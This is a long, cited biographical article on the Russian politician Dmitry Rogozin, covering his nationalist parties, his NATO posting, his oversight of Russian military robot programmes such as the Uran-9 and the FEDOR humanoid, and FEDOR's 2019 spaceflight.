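# Dmitry Rogozin's career and the place of military robots in it

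## Nationalist politician and envoy to NATO, to 2011

Dmitry Rogozin (born 1963) is a Russian nationalist politician who trained as a journalist but has worked close to the military for much of his career. He sat in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, from 1997 to 2007, and was Russia's ambassador to NATO from 2008 to 2011. He oversaw the defence and space industries as deputy prime minister from December 2011 to May 2018, and ran the state space corporation Roscosmos until July 2022. Since September 2023 he has represented Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region, which Russia partly occupies, in the upper house, and since 2024 he has commanded BARS-Sarmat, a volunteer unit for drones and robots. He has a place in the history of military robots because he had a say in what Russia's arms makers developed while he was deputy prime minister, and has since tried out machines at the front in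 Ukraine.

### Degrees of machine control

Russians commonly use "combat robot" for any uncrewed military machine, whether a person steers it or it acts on its own. The differences are easiest to see in a single case, such as when an armed uncrewed ground vehicle comes across an enemy tank.

If the vehicle is remote-controlled, an operator some distance away sees the tank through the vehicle's camera, aims the weapon and fires it. With a human in the loop, the software may detect the tank, classify it as a target and aim the gun, but it cannot fire until a person approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the vehicle will attack unless a person monitoring it intervenes. A fully autonomous vehicle finds and attacks the tank without anyone approving the attack or standing by to stop it.

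An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. This includes a human-on-the-loop vehicle, whose operator can interrupt an attack but does not have to approve it. If jamming cuts the radio link, the operator can no longer interrupt, and the vehicle may go ahead and attack unless its designers have programmed it to stop. A remote-controlled vehicle cannot fire without the link. A vehicle that can drive itself across a field may still need a person to fire its weapon.

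Russian military writers have defined robots in different ways. Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, collected their definitions from 1983 onwards. A 2016 article sorted robots into three generations: controlled devices, which were the most widespread, then semi-autonomous ones, then autonomous ones that would need self-learning software. A 2019 article in the journal *Military Thought* defined a robot as a system that functions independently of a human being, which would exclude every remote-controlled vehicle. In practice, robots had much less independence. In another 2019 article cited by Thomas, two Russian specialists wrote that only a human, working by remote control, was trusted with the decision to open fire. When a Russian official promises "robots", the word alone therefore doesn't show whether a human or a machine will make that decision.

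### The Congress of Russian Communities

Rogozin comes from the family of a Soviet military scientist. He took a degree in international journalism at Moscow State University in 1986 and, according to Neftegaz.ru's *Rogozin Dmitry*, became president of an association of young Soviet political leaders in 1990. He later earned two doctorates while working as a politician, one in philosophy with a thesis on the theory of war and one in technical sciences in a speciality covering weapons theory and systems.

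In 1992 he fought as a volunteer against Moldovan forces in Transnistria, a strip of Moldova that had declared independence. He also got to know Alexander Lebed, the general commanding the Russian army stationed there.

The break-up of the Soviet Union left millions of Russians living in other countries, and their cause became Rogozin's first political platform. In March 1993 he created the Congress of Russian Communities to represent Russians and Russian speakers in the former Soviet republics. Some biographies call Lebed its founder or leader, but Zhukov's *Profiles of Political Parties*, written during the 1995 election campaign, and Petrov's *Congress of Russian Communities* both name Rogozin as the founder. When the organisation set up a Russian wing to contest elections, Yuri Skokov, a former secretary of the national Security Council, chaired its national council and Rogozin headed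 the executive committee. Lebed, the best known of the three, joined as the second candidate on the list, behind Skokov.

Zhukov reported that many analysts expected the Congress to be among the winners of the December 1995 Duma election. It took 4.3% of the vote, just under the 5% needed for seats from the party list, and won only five of the ninety single-member districts it contested. In Petrov's view, voters liked the programme but wanted General Lebed at the top of the list, not an unknown official. The Congress drew the same lesson and nominated Lebed for president in January 1996. Jamestown Foundation's *KRO Officially Nominates Lebed for President* (1996) noted that this raised him above Skokov, who had failed to win a seat. The nomination may have started the later confusion about the leadership.

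Rogozin outlasted both men in the organisation and by 1997 was its sole head. That year he won a by-election to the Duma in the Voronezh region, south of Moscow, under the slogan "We are Russians! God is with us!" According to Petrov, his platform combined "immemorial Russian values" with advanced technology, which suited his later jobs. The Congress joined the Fatherland movement of Moscow's mayor, Yuri Luzhkov, before the 1999 election, but lost influence there, left, and finished with 0.6% of the vote. Rogozin kept his own district, joined a pro-government group of deputies and in January 2000 became chair of the Duma's international affairs committee.

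In 2002 the new president, Vladimir Putin, made Rogozin his representative for talks with the European Union about Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Both countries were about to join the EU, which threatened free travel between Kaliningrad and the rest of Russia. The Moscow Times' *Rogozin Would Make an Excellent President* (2011), an admiring opinion piece by a man who was Rogozin's senior adviser in 2002, describes the episode. The praise comes from a friend, but the appointment shows that the Kremlin trusted Rogozin with a delicate negotiation before he became its opponent.

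### Rodina

Rodina ("Motherland") began in 2003 as an electoral bloc, a joint list of several small parties and movements. Its founders included Rogozin, Skokov, the nationalist Sergey Baburin and the economist Sergey Glazyev, who had entered the previous Duma on the Communist list. *The Second Coming of Rodina* (Horvath and Lever, 2024) calls the bloc a fabrication of Kremlin "political technologists", the Russian term for campaign strategists, who wanted to take votes from the Communist Party. It quotes the political analyst Sergei Markov, who said that the Kremlin had put Rogozin in the bloc as Glazyev's "commissar, his controller". The journalist Anna Politkovskaya also thought that Kremlin spin doctors had created Rodina, but she believed they wanted to keep moderate nationalists away from the more extreme National Bolsheviks.

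The case rests on what insiders and observers have said, and on who gained. Horvath and Lever acknowledge that this kind of informal management leaves no trace in public sources, and that nothing has emerged about Rodina like the messages between handlers and activists revealed in court about another nationalist group. The gains are clear from the election results. Rodina won about 9% of the vote and 37 of the 450 seats, the Communist vote fell from 24% to 13%, and two liberal parties that had troubled the Kremlin lost their place in parliament.

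Rogozin boasted that Rodina was "the president's spetsnaz", a reference to Russia's special forces. Glazyev, however, ran against Putin in the presidential election of March 2004. Rogozin backed Putin, took the bloc's name for a party of his own and pushed Glazyev out, but this did not repair the bloc's relations with the presidential administration. According to a Rodina deputy whom Horvath and Lever cite, officials had seen Glazyev's candidacy as a deception, and the administration stopped treating the bloc as a potential ally.

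With little left to gain from loyalty, Rogozin turned to opposition. His model was Ukraine's Orange Revolution, in which mass protests had overturned a fraudulent presidential vote at the end of 2004. When demonstrations against welfare reforms broke out in Russian cities in early 2005, Rogozin and several other deputies went on hunger strike in their Duma offices, and the authorities cut the internet connection that was carrying video of it. On 19 February he announced that Rodina was no longer the president's spetsnaz and would coordinate protests as the "leading opposition force". The party changed its colour from red to lemon yellow, and members of its youth wing travelled to Kyiv to study the Ukrainians' methods.

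A court removed Rodina from the ballot for the Moscow city election of December 2005, in which polls had put the party second with close to 25%. The rival Liberal Democratic Party, itself nationalist, had complained that Rodina's campaign advertisement incited racial hatred. The advertisement showed supposed immigrants from the Caucasus throwing watermelon rinds in the path of a blonde woman with a pram. Rogozin and the head of the party's Moscow list then appeared, rebuked them and asked whether they spoke Russian, and the film ended with a call to clear the city of rubbish.

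Horvath and Lever agree that the advertisement incited racial hatred, but regard it as the pretext for the ban. Later events support their view. Courts disqualified the party from seven of eight regional elections in March 2006, on varying grounds. Television channels kept Rogozin off the air, and governors privately advised local party leaders to drop him. Police raided the Rostov branch and found extremist literature, which gave the authorities grounds to annul his nomination to the next party congress. He resigned as leader on 24 March 2006, and later that year Rodina merged into A Just Russia, a social democratic party loyal to the Kremlin.

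In May 2007 Rogozin launched another party, Great Russia, with support from the Movement Against Illegal Immigration. He predicted that it would win a quarter of the vote in that year's Duma election, but officials refused to register it in July and again in September, so it could not stand.

### Envoy to NATO

On 10 January 2008 the Kremlin announced that Putin had named Rogozin Russia's permanent representative to NATO. The Duma's foreign affairs committee, which Rogozin had once chaired, had already approved him unanimously in November, according to *Putin appoints ‘nationalist’ Rogozin as Russia’s NATO envoy*. Horvath and Lever report that Rogozin, for his part, conceded that his career in party politics was over and took the post. Putin's motives can only be inferred. Rogozin had represented the president abroad before, and his quarrel with the Kremlin had been about power and policy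 at home. The two held similar views of the West. Trend's *Putin appoints flamboyant nationalist as Russia's NATO envoy* (2008) reported that Rogozin had called NATO a tool of aggressive American interests and promised to oppose both US missile defence plans and independence for Kosovo, and Dawn added that he wanted Russia to rearm against the alliance. A posting to Brussels also removed a capable organiser of protests from Moscow two months before a presidential election.

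Russia was not a member of NATO, so its envoy worked mainly through the NATO-Russia Council, a standing forum of the member states and Russia. The first dispute was over Ukraine and Georgia, which wanted a Membership Action Plan, NATO's programme for preparing countries to join. Rogozin campaigned against it, and when the alliance declined to grant the plans in April 2008, he said NATO would never invite such "bankrupt scandalous regimes". Ihor Sahach, a former Ukrainian envoy to NATO, called him a cog in an information war and said he did not understand some of Rogozin's slang.

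In August 2008, Russia and Georgia fought a five-day war over the breakaway region of South Ossetia. NATO suspended formal meetings of the NATO-Russia Council until the following year, leaving Rogozin without the main channel between Russia and the alliance. He saw his job as only partly diplomatic. The Atlantic Council's *Rogozin* quotes him as saying that Russian diplomats and intelligence officers had to be inside the alliance's affairs all the time and "prevent the Americans from being alone with the Europeans".

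On 18 February 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev, who had succeeded Putin in 2008, gave Rogozin a second, newly created post as special representative for missile defence cooperation with NATO. The United States planned to place interceptors in Europe to shoot down incoming missiles, and NATO had adopted the project as its own at its Lisbon summit in November 2010. Washington named Iran as the threat, but Moscow feared that the interceptors could in time stop some of Russia's nuclear missiles and so weaken its ability to retaliate. According to Interfax's *Duties of Russia's missile defense envoy explained*, Rogozin was to discuss the shape of a future European system and who would be responsible for which part of it, and to set up a working group to coordinate the Russian agencies involved.

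From the start, NATO favoured two separate missile defence systems that would exchange information, while Moscow insisted on a joint one (RIA Novosti, *Medvedev appoints NATO envoy chief missile defense negotiator*, 2011). Rogozin called himself an optimist about a compromise, but by July he was disputing American assurances that interceptors in Poland could not catch Russian intercontinental missiles. He wrote in the Russian press that if missiles could threaten Europe only from the south, the technical explanations left the simplest questions unanswered (Rogozin, *On the Dirty Rags of the Cold War*, 2011). He also used the prospect of a Russian build-up as leverage, telling Interfax that the less Russia's diplomats obtained, the more substantial the military response would be (Atlantic Council, *Russian negotiator warns NATO over missile defense plans*).

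Russia also demanded legally binding limits on American missile defence. Project Syndicate's commentary *Getting to Yes on Missile Defense* judged these politically impossible for Washington to accept. It also noted that Russia's foreign and defence ministries each claimed the lead in the talks, so Rogozin's authority was narrower than his title suggests. He could coordinate and argue, but he did not decide what weapons Russia built. The talks had produced no agreement when he left Brussels in December 2011. Medvedev relieved him of the envoy's title the following April, citing his workload, though TASS's *Medvedev approves Rogozin as head of group on cooperation with NATO* reported that he still chaired the working group.

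Rogozin's public statements on weapons in these years were mostly about missiles. He also edited a reference work, *War and Peace in Terms and Definitions* (2011). *Compass in the world of war and peace* (Tulupova, 2012) is a review of it. Apart from any entries in that book, no statement by Rogozin on robots from before 2012 is readily found.

### The return to domestic politics

By 2011 the Kremlin needed Rogozin at home. Street protests were growing, support for the ruling United Russia party was falling, and some nationalists had begun to work with the liberal opposition just as Putin prepared to return to the presidency. Horvath and Lever argue that the authorities wanted a loyal outlet for nationalist anger, and Rogozin could offer them two well-known brands and an old network. On 29 September, while still ambassador, he presided over the congress of a new movement, Rodina-Congress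 of Russian Communities. He opened with the line about immigrants "coming in large numbers" from the banned 2005 advertisement. He then urged the audience to back Putin's Popular Front, a coalition of civic groups, and to stop "freezing at Russian marches", the annual nationalist street rallies. He told them it was time to move into the offices where the state makes its strategic decisions. Within three months he became deputy prime minister for the defence industry.

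## Deputy prime minister for the defence industry, 2011–2018

President Medvedev appointed Rogozin deputy prime minister on 23 December 2011, replacing Sergei Ivanov, a long-standing ally of Putin. Rogozin took over the arms industry after Russia had pledged 20 trillion roubles, then about $638 billion, to re-equip its forces over ten years. But manufacturers were failing to meet their contracts, commanders complained that the products fell short of modern combat standards, and the chief military prosecutor said that a fifth of the annual defence budget was being stolen, according to The Moscow Times' *Rogozin Promises 'Iron Fist' To Stop Defense Corruption* (2011). Rogozin promised that every rouble would reach its destination.

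### Powers of the post

Rogozin worked mainly through the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinates arms development and production between the government, the military and industry. A presidential decree of January 2012 made him its chairman and allowed him to submit draft decrees on the defence industry to the president, TASS reported. He said the commission would also act as a "price arbiter" when the Defence Ministry and manufacturers disagreed over costs, according to RIA Novosti (2012).

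Rogozin's commission drafted the state armament programme, Russia's multi-year plan for developing and buying weapons. In September 2012 he told reporters that work on the programme for 2016–2025 would begin that autumn, and that he was already collecting orders for new systems from state customers, "primarily the Armed Forces" (Interfax, 2012). The commission's job was to turn these requests into a plan that factories could carry out.

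He was also responsible for the space industry, which employed about 250,000 people. Senior officials put its productivity at an eighth of the American level. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Space and Robotic Technology* (2013) describes Rogozin's remedy, which was to merge the makers of rockets and satellites into one state-controlled corporation and leave the space agency Roscosmos as the customer.

The Defence Ministry, not Rogozin, had the power to order robots for the army. Under Sergei Shoigu, minister from late 2012, it had its own research system and its own robots. A general involved in setting up the research system said that it would not duplicate the work of the foundation Rogozin had just created (The Moscow Times (2013)). In August 2013 a deputy defence minister announced a tracked robot with a hybrid engine for jobs such as mine clearing, and hoped to show a prototype the following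 year, according to Interfax's *First samples of unique robot for military purposes*. A government order of February 2014 gave the ministry a robotics research and testing centre. Its head, Sergei Popov, told Military Review, in *Artificial intelligence recruits young scientists*, that until then various departments had dealt with robots separately and without a clear plan.

The ministry was at least as ambitious about robots as Rogozin was. It planned to have robots guarding nuclear missile sites by 2020 that could travel at up to 45 kilometres per hour and fight for ten hours (The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014)). In 2016 another deputy minister, Pavel Popov, described a programme to "robotise" the army with special units of machines able to act independently on the battlefield (The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'*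 (2016)). So a Russian announcement about combat robots from these years may have had little to do with Rogozin.

Rogozin's authority shrank in September 2014, when Putin took the chair of the Military-Industrial Commission and moved it from the government to the presidency. Rogozin became Putin's deputy. Putin said he made the change because the commission would now deal largely with replacing imports, and so would have to coordinate agencies outside the government as well as ministries (Interfax's *Putin heads military industrial committee, Rogozin becomes deputy* (2014)). Ruslan Pukhov, director of an independent defence think tank in Moscow, thought the industry's seemingly insurmountable problems had forced Putin to step in.

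The new executive secretary was Yury Borisov, a deputy defence minister who had earlier been Rogozin's first deputy on the commission. RANE's *Putin Takes Greater Control of Russia's Defense Sector* (2014) interpreted this as a balance between Rogozin, who was close to the manufacturers, and Borisov, who was close to Shoigu and the military. The columnist Alexander Golts (2014) thought that Rogozin had lost, and that the military would now set the agenda and prepare the decisions while Shoigu controlled the money.

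Rogozin remained involved in the commission's work. In March 2015 he announced that its board had discussed a research plan for new weapons (Interfax's *Military-Industrial Commission discusses program to develop weapon systems* (2015)), and in January 2017 he reported to Putin on a list of 27 weapons projects, each with a lead company and a chief designer. But the board had worked on the arrangements for these projects with the Defence Ministry and two other agencies (Interfax's *Military-Industrial Commission approves 27 projects to create general-purpose weapon systems* (2017)), so the list does not show who made the final decisions.

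### The 2014 sanctions

Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014 over its annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The confrontation cut Russia's defence industry off from high-quality foreign components and Western credit (The Moscow Times' *Putin Tightens Grip on Russian Defense Industry*).

In October 2013, before the sanctions, Rogozin told Putin that components made up 95% of any satellite and that foreign export controls already made some of them impossible to import. The same year, the analysts Klabukov, Kramnik and Lebedev surveyed the industry for the commission's public council, an advisory body. Their paper, *Фонд перспективных исследований в системе оборонных инноваций* ("The Foundation for Advanced Research Projects in the system of defence innovation", 2013), sorted military technologies by how well Russia could develop them alone. Combat aircraft,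 submarines and tanks were in the strongest group. Ground robots and small and medium drones were in the middle group, where Russia depended on foreign partners. Electronic components, optics and strike drones were in the weakest. Uncrewed vehicles need electronics and optics to see and steer, so the sanctions affected the parts of robots that Russia was least able to develop itself.

### The Foundation for Advanced Research Projects

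Rogozin had more direct influence over robots through the Foundation for Advanced Research Projects, a state fund for high-risk military research. Its model was DARPA, the US defence research agency. Medvedev had raised the idea in 2010 (JD Supra, *CIS Legal Update*, 2013), and Rogozin pushed it through in 2012. He said the foundation's purpose was to close a gap with the West after twenty years of stagnation in Russian military science, and he named drones as one of the main problem areas (DefenseMirror, *Russia’s New Defense Research Agency To Pursue “High Risk” R&D Projects*, 2012).

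Russia was far behind in established industrial technology, and Klabukov and colleagues thought that repeating the success of today's leaders would take more effort than competing in fields that no country had yet turned into industries. They listed robotics as one of five such fields. They argued that Russia needed as much automation as it could get because it had relatively few people and a long, troubled southern border.

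Putin signed the law on the foundation in October 2012 and appointed its board the following January, with Rogozin as chairman. The board had fifteen seats: seven for the government, seven for the president's representatives and one for the foundation's director general. The foundation answered to the government as a whole, not to the Defence Ministry. According to TASS, Rogozin said this was because the interior ministry and the FSB, the domestic security service, also needed breakthrough research. The arrangement also let him sponsor work on robots without going through Shoigu, although the money still came from the state armament programme.

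Companies and members of the public sent in proposals, a scientific and technical council made recommendations, and the board approved projects. Rogozin said that task forces, staffed largely from universities, would then spend three to five years finding out whether an idea was feasible (Medetsky, 2013, *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed*). The state owned the results and could pass them on to ministries or companies. By January 2014 the foundation had 12 main projects, chosen from 1,000 proposals, and a staff of 30, about a third of the number planned.

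On 7 August 2013 the foundation's board approved its first three-year programme of eight projects, for which the foundation received 2.3 billion roubles (about $70 million) that year. About 170 million roubles went to the most ambitious project, the "soldier of the future", assigned to the Kurchatov Institute, a Moscow research centre best known for nuclear physics. The aim was to keep the human as far as possible from enemy fire, in control of the robotic devices "fighting for him". A foundation representative denied that anyone was building a cyborg, although The Moscow Times headlined its article *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers*. The plan was for remote control or something close to it, and the foundation did not expect to implement it until after 2020.

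The foundation's budget for 2014 was 3.3 billion roubles ($100 million), about a thirtieth of DARPA's. The Moscow Times' *Weapons Research Agency Strives To Rival U.S. Counterpart* called this an increase, but the foundation's spokesman called it a 12.5% cut in RIA Novosti's *Russian Military Research Agency to Get $100M in 2014* (2014). A cut of that size would put the 2013 total closer to 3.8 billion roubles than 2.3 billion. The lower figure may cover only the projects and exclude the cost of setting up the agency, but neither report explains the difference.

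Critics worried more about people than money. Golts said that Russia had no community of experts who could pick out promising ideas, and that its factories were too outdated to make new high-tech products. Igor Korotchenko, who edited the magazine *National Defense*, liked the idea of the foundation but said that its projects mostly drew on past research. He was right about the early years. *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021) found that the foundation began with Soviet-era projects that other companies had developed, and only gradually moved on to artificial intelligence and uncrewed vehicles such as Marker.

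In January 2016 Putin said that the board had approved several dozen projects and that seven were complete. He wanted the foundation to pay special attention to combat robots, but with state revenue falling, he warned that anything that was not an absolute priority might have to wait. He wanted work on soldiers' equipment, small arms and surveillance systems finished first, according to the Kremlin's transcript, *Meeting on the Advanced Research Fund’s development* (2016).

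### Promises of combat robots

Rogozin began to talk regularly about robots in 2013, at first making fairly modest claims. In May he said that Russian experts were developing machines to evacuate casualties from terrorist attacks and to fight the attackers (Popular Science's *Russia Is Building Robots To 'Neutralize' Terrorists* (2013)). On 4 June he announced a military robotics laboratory at the Degtyarev arms factory in Kovrov, east of Moscow. He said the state and private investors would share the costs, and admitted that the project carried serious risks (RIA Novosti's *Russia to Build Military Robots Lab* (2013)). Eleven months later Oleg Bochkarev, a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, said the new laboratory was "built and already functioning". The Moscow Times noted that he gave no details of the laboratory's location or work.

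Rogozin expanded the plan at an arms fair in Nizhny Tagil in September 2013, saying that the next armament programme, due to start in 2016, would produce robots for use on land, in the air, in space and under water (The Moscow Times' *Rogozin Outlines Plans for New Weapons at Arms Expo*). He told journalists that the future soldier would "do the job of five" by operating weapons from beyond the enemy's range. He pointed to a remote-controlled fire engine on show at the fair and argued that if Russia could build that, it could build any remote-controlled vehicle.

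The argument ignores that a military robot, unlike a fire engine working in a burning arsenal, has to contend with an enemy who jams its radio link, hides from its cameras and shoots at it. Eurasia Daily Monitor noted at the time that Rogozin was more comfortable discussing the next armament programme than the one in progress, whose failures he overlooked.

Rogozin gave his fullest account of what he wanted from military robots in a March 2014 interview with the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, which Alexandrova summarised for the state news agency in *Russia creating combatant androids of Avatar type*. Most Russian military robots of the time were remote-controlled platforms, each run by a team. Rogozin compared them to the Red Army's radio-controlled "teletanks" of the 1930s and called the approach outdated and often "simply unacceptable". He wanted smart, versatile robots, several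 of which could be operated by one person. He thought the most versatile would be a humanoid that copied its operator's movements, the project that became FEDOR. He also proposed an experimental military unit to test robots and tactics in conditions close to real combat.

In the same interview Rogozin mentioned a combat system capable of "delivering strikes on its own", but did not elaborate, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Wants In on a Killer Robot Future*. The phrase could describe an autonomous weapon or a machine that carries out an attack after an operator has approved it. One leading Russian analyst, who refused to be named, dismissed the whole story as nonsense. Alexander Khramchikhin of the Institute for Political and Military Analysis thought fully autonomous weapons would probably define future warfare, but would not predict when Russia might have them.

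The usual justification was that robots would save soldiers' lives. Voice of Russia's *Combat robots to become Russian army new recruits* (2014) quoted Rogozin as saying that battles had to be fought without contact "so that our boys do not die". On 28 October 2016, he gave students and young scientists in the Siberian city of Tomsk two more reasons. He said the war in Syria had shown him that weapons designed in the Soviet era had reached their limits and that "the future belongs to robotics and unmanned aircraft". He also said, according to TASS, that Russia had too few people to defend so large a territory, the argument the commission's advisers had made three years earlier.

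On the same visit he told students at Tomsk Polytechnic University that Russia was safe from nuclear attack for now, but that hypersonic warheads would soon change this. The danger he saw was that "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine", not surrender to NATO (The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike*).

Rogozin was promoting battlefield weapons, while his warning concerned nuclear retaliation, where one mistaken decision could kill millions. The two positions do not contradict each other outright, because someone can reasonably want robots that clear mines, or even shoot at tanks, and still insist that a person decides whether to launch nuclear missiles.

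His reasons are harder to reconcile. Faster warheads leave less time to decide, which is presumably why he expected people to hand the decision to machines. A tank battle creates the same pressure on a smaller scale, because a machine that waits for permission may be destroyed before it fires. In 2014 Rogozin wanted robots that depended less on their operators, and in 2016 he feared where dependence on machines would lead, but he offered no rule for which decisions a person must keep. There is also no sign that the warning changed what he asked the industry to build.

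### The Uran-9 and other results

The armament programme that was supposed to pay for his robots started late, and *Russia's New State Armament Programme* (Connolly and Boulegue, 2018) describes the delay as considerable. In January 2015 the government had still not agreed on funding for the programme, and Rogozin blamed the changing economic forecast (Gaidar Institute's *Military-Industrial Commission meeting summary*). Putin approved a new programme, running to 2027, in December 2017, five months before Rogozin left the job.

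Factories did produce a range of prototypes in the meantime, including the Uran-9, an uncrewed ground vehicle designed to destroy buildings and moving targets. According to Thomas, its weapons include automatic guns, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. The Russian military tested it in Syria in 2018, the analyst Samuel Bendett recounts in an article for the Modern War Institute (2023). The military then admitted publicly that such technology was essentially not ready for direct combat and was better suited to stationary or guard duties under an operator's direct supervision.

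A vehicle in a fixed post does not have to cross contested ground, and a nearby operator can keep watch over it. Rogozin had promised much more than this. He had wanted to replace crews of minders with one person in charge of several smart machines, but the military concluded that even one machine needed close supervision. The ministry still bought a number of Uran-9s in 2021, saying that the vehicle had undergone the necessary changes. Bendett found little public sign of their use beyond a brief appearance in an exercise that year.

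Other projects came closer to what Rogozin had described. Thomas cites a 2019 Russian article on Unikum, a control system that can run ten robots at once, assign them roles, send them to good positions and search for targets. An operator remains responsible for the attack. Russia made more progress with drones than with ground robots. Bendett and colleagues credit it with building a fully fledged drone industry after the 2008 war with Georgia exposed the need for one. That effort began before Rogozin took office. In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, Nadibaidze (2022) judged that Russia was still better at remotely controlled and automated weapons (an approach Rogozin had called outdated in 2014) than at building machine learning into them.

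Writers on Russian robots often repeat a target of 30% robotic equipment by 2025. Thomas found the figure in a 2017 article in the Russian *Army Journal* by an S. Popov, possibly the same Popov who ran the Defence Ministry's robotics centre. Popov wrote that robots were expected to make up 30% of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Russian author who claimed in 2016 that the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030. Neither passage attributes the figure to Rogozin or to an approved Russian plan.

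Rogozin left the government in May 2018, and Borisov succeeded him. Within three months Borisov said the Foundation for Advanced Research Projects was heading in the right direction but worked too little with the Defence Ministry. He wanted its main areas of research to follow from the military's strategy, which was a matter for the General Staff (Interfax's *Work of Prospective Research Foundation to be adjusted*).

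## Head of Roscosmos, 2018–2022

Rogozin was not in the new cabinet that Medvedev formed in May 2018. On 24 May, six days after the government took office, Putin offered him the post of head of Roscosmos, the state corporation that runs Russia's space programme and controls most of the companies that build its rockets, satellites and spacecraft.

Before taking direct responsibility for Roscosmos in 2018, Rogozin had supervised it as deputy prime minister. He had overseen the merger of the old space agency and its suppliers into a single corporation and had chaired the corporation's supervisory board, according to Interfax's *Putin proposes that Rogozin head Roscosmos* (2018). After earlier failures, he had also replaced two heads of Roscosmos, in 2013 and 2015, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Rogozin Gets Down to Work as New Head of Roscosmos* (2018).

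At Roscosmos, Rogozin gained direct command of factories, launch sites and staff, but lost his cabinet seat and his authority over the rest of the arms industry, which went to Borisov. The National Interest's *Russia's Shifting Defense Establishment* (2018) called Roscosmos a consolation prize, but noted that he was still deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission and chairman of the board of the Foundation for Advanced Research Projects. So in July 2018, at least, he still had a say in robot research.

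Very little of Rogozin's job at Roscosmos concerned military robots. The foundation, not Roscosmos, was responsible for experimental ground vehicles such as Marker. The main link between his old post and his new one was a humanoid robot that he promoted as a soldier and then sent into space.

Putin told Rogozin to carry out his own earlier proposals for the industry and to hire people who knew it from the inside. Independent experts expected little. Vadim Lukashevich said he lacked the necessary education and called him "the head of the industry's burial party". Vitaly Yegorov worried about cooperation with the United States, one of the few areas that the quarrel over Ukraine had not yet damaged, according to *Putin taps firebrand to head embattled space agency* (2018).

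### FEDOR: from soldier to cosmonaut

In January 2014 Rogozin told the television channel NTV about plans for robotic "avatars" that would reproduce their operators' smallest movements. The Moscow Times' *Government Funds Program for Creating Robot Avatars* reported that the government would spend 3 billion roubles ($87 million) on them that year. That figure was almost certainly the foundation's whole annual budget, which had to cover 12 projects. RIA Novosti had put the budget at 3.3 billion roubles a few days earlier.

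That March, Rogozin called the machine a combat android and said nothing like it existed anywhere in the world. According to Alexandrova, field tests in 2015 were to include crossing an obstacle course, working with various tools and driving a car. In January 2015, Putin inspected a human-like combat robot at a research institute outside Moscow. In June, the head of the foundation said its prototype would learn to run and complete an obstacle course by the end of the year (*Russia's Terminator-Style Killer Robot to Learn to Run*, The Moscow Times, 2015).

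The developers described a different purpose. Yevgeny Dudorov, executive director of the manufacturer, Android Technology, said in "FEDOR" (*The New Defence Order. Strategy*) that the project was called "Salvager" and was meant to develop technology for emergency work with the least possible risk to people. ITMO News also describes FEDOR as a rescue robot commissioned by the emergencies ministry, and says it drew on two earlier robots the company had made for Roscosmos.

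The two accounts are compatible, since the same robot hand can hold a drill or a pistol. Rogozin himself argued for humanoids on the grounds that one machine could clear mines, treat the wounded or use a weapon. But the customer was a rescue service, and the combat role came mainly from Rogozin and the foundation's interest in keeping soldiers away from enemy fire.

In October 2016 Rogozin announced that androids would also pilot the Federation, a new spacecraft due to fly in 2021, The Moscow Times reported. In April 2017 he posted a video of FEDOR shooting at targets with a pistol in each hand. The video caused alarm abroad, and Rogozin replied that Russia was not creating a Terminator. One parts supplier broke off its relationship with the project anyway.

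Rogozin was right about the technology, since FEDOR mostly copied a person's movements and could do only a few things without an operator. The footage did not show it choosing whom to shoot. But he was partly responsible for the alarm, because he had spent 2014 advertising a combat android and had published the footage of FEDOR with pistols.

Dudorov said the emergencies ministry was not ready to use humanoid robots in the near future. Android Technology looked for other customers and offered its results to the nuclear corporation Rosatom and to Roscosmos. The company then had to modify FEDOR considerably to meet even the minimum standards for research equipment in orbit.

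### How the suit works

FEDOR's operator wears a head-mounted display and a rigid exoskeleton with sensors, hinged joints and motors. When the operator bends an elbow, the sensors register the movement, a computer relays it, and the robot's motors bend its elbow to match. The 2014 plans also called for force feedback, so that an operator closing the robot's hand around an object would feel resistance and could judge how hard to grip. According to Dudorov, a joystick or laptop can also control FEDOR, but less naturally and less precisely.

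Aboard the space station, the control device was plugged into a laptop, which sent commands to the robot over a network connection. Dudorov said this was for safety. The operator was on the station with the robot and so avoided the long radio delay of controlling it from Earth. Conditions were also much easier than an army would face, because nobody was trying to jam the connection.

Dudorov told TASS on the day of the launch that a fully autonomous robot with artificial intelligence was at least 10 to 15 years away and would cost 5–10 billion roubles, or $75–150 million (*Russian AI robot can be created in 15 years*).

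### Two weeks in orbit

Roscosmos launched FEDOR from the Baikonur cosmodrome in Kazakhstan on 22 August 2019, under the call sign Skybot F-850. It was the first humanoid robot Russia had sent into space, eight years after NASA's Robonaut 2. It sat in the pilot's seat of a Soyuz capsule but did not steer (DW, *Russian robot Fedor's capsule fails to dock*, 2019). The Federation spacecraft, which androids were supposed to pilot, had not flown when Rogozin left Roscosmos.

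Roscosmos made the flight mainly to test the capsule on a newer rocket before putting people on board (NASASpaceflight, 2019). The newer rocket rolls after lift-off to turn onto its course. The capsule's escape system would have treated this roll as a failure and pulled the capsule away, so engineers had changed the software. The robot, FEDOR, had a secondary role, supplying data on acceleration and temperature inside the cabin.

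The first attempt to dock, on 24 August, failed because of a faulty signal amplifier on the station. Cosmonauts had to move another Soyuz to free a different port, and FEDOR's capsule docked there on 27 August.

Roscosmos reported one useful result, from 30 August, when FEDOR joined plug connectors in an exercise that simulated cable repairs on the outside of the station. But the cosmonaut Alexei Ovchinin needed more than a dozen attempts to switch the robot on and asked mission control whether to "bash it with a hammer". In one video FEDOR held a drill so shakily that Ovchinin took it away. Its long legs were no use in weightlessness, and Roscosmos had immobilised them for the trip. No one had programmed the robot to move around by gripping the station's handrails, according to *Russia terminates robot Fedor after space odyssey* (2019).

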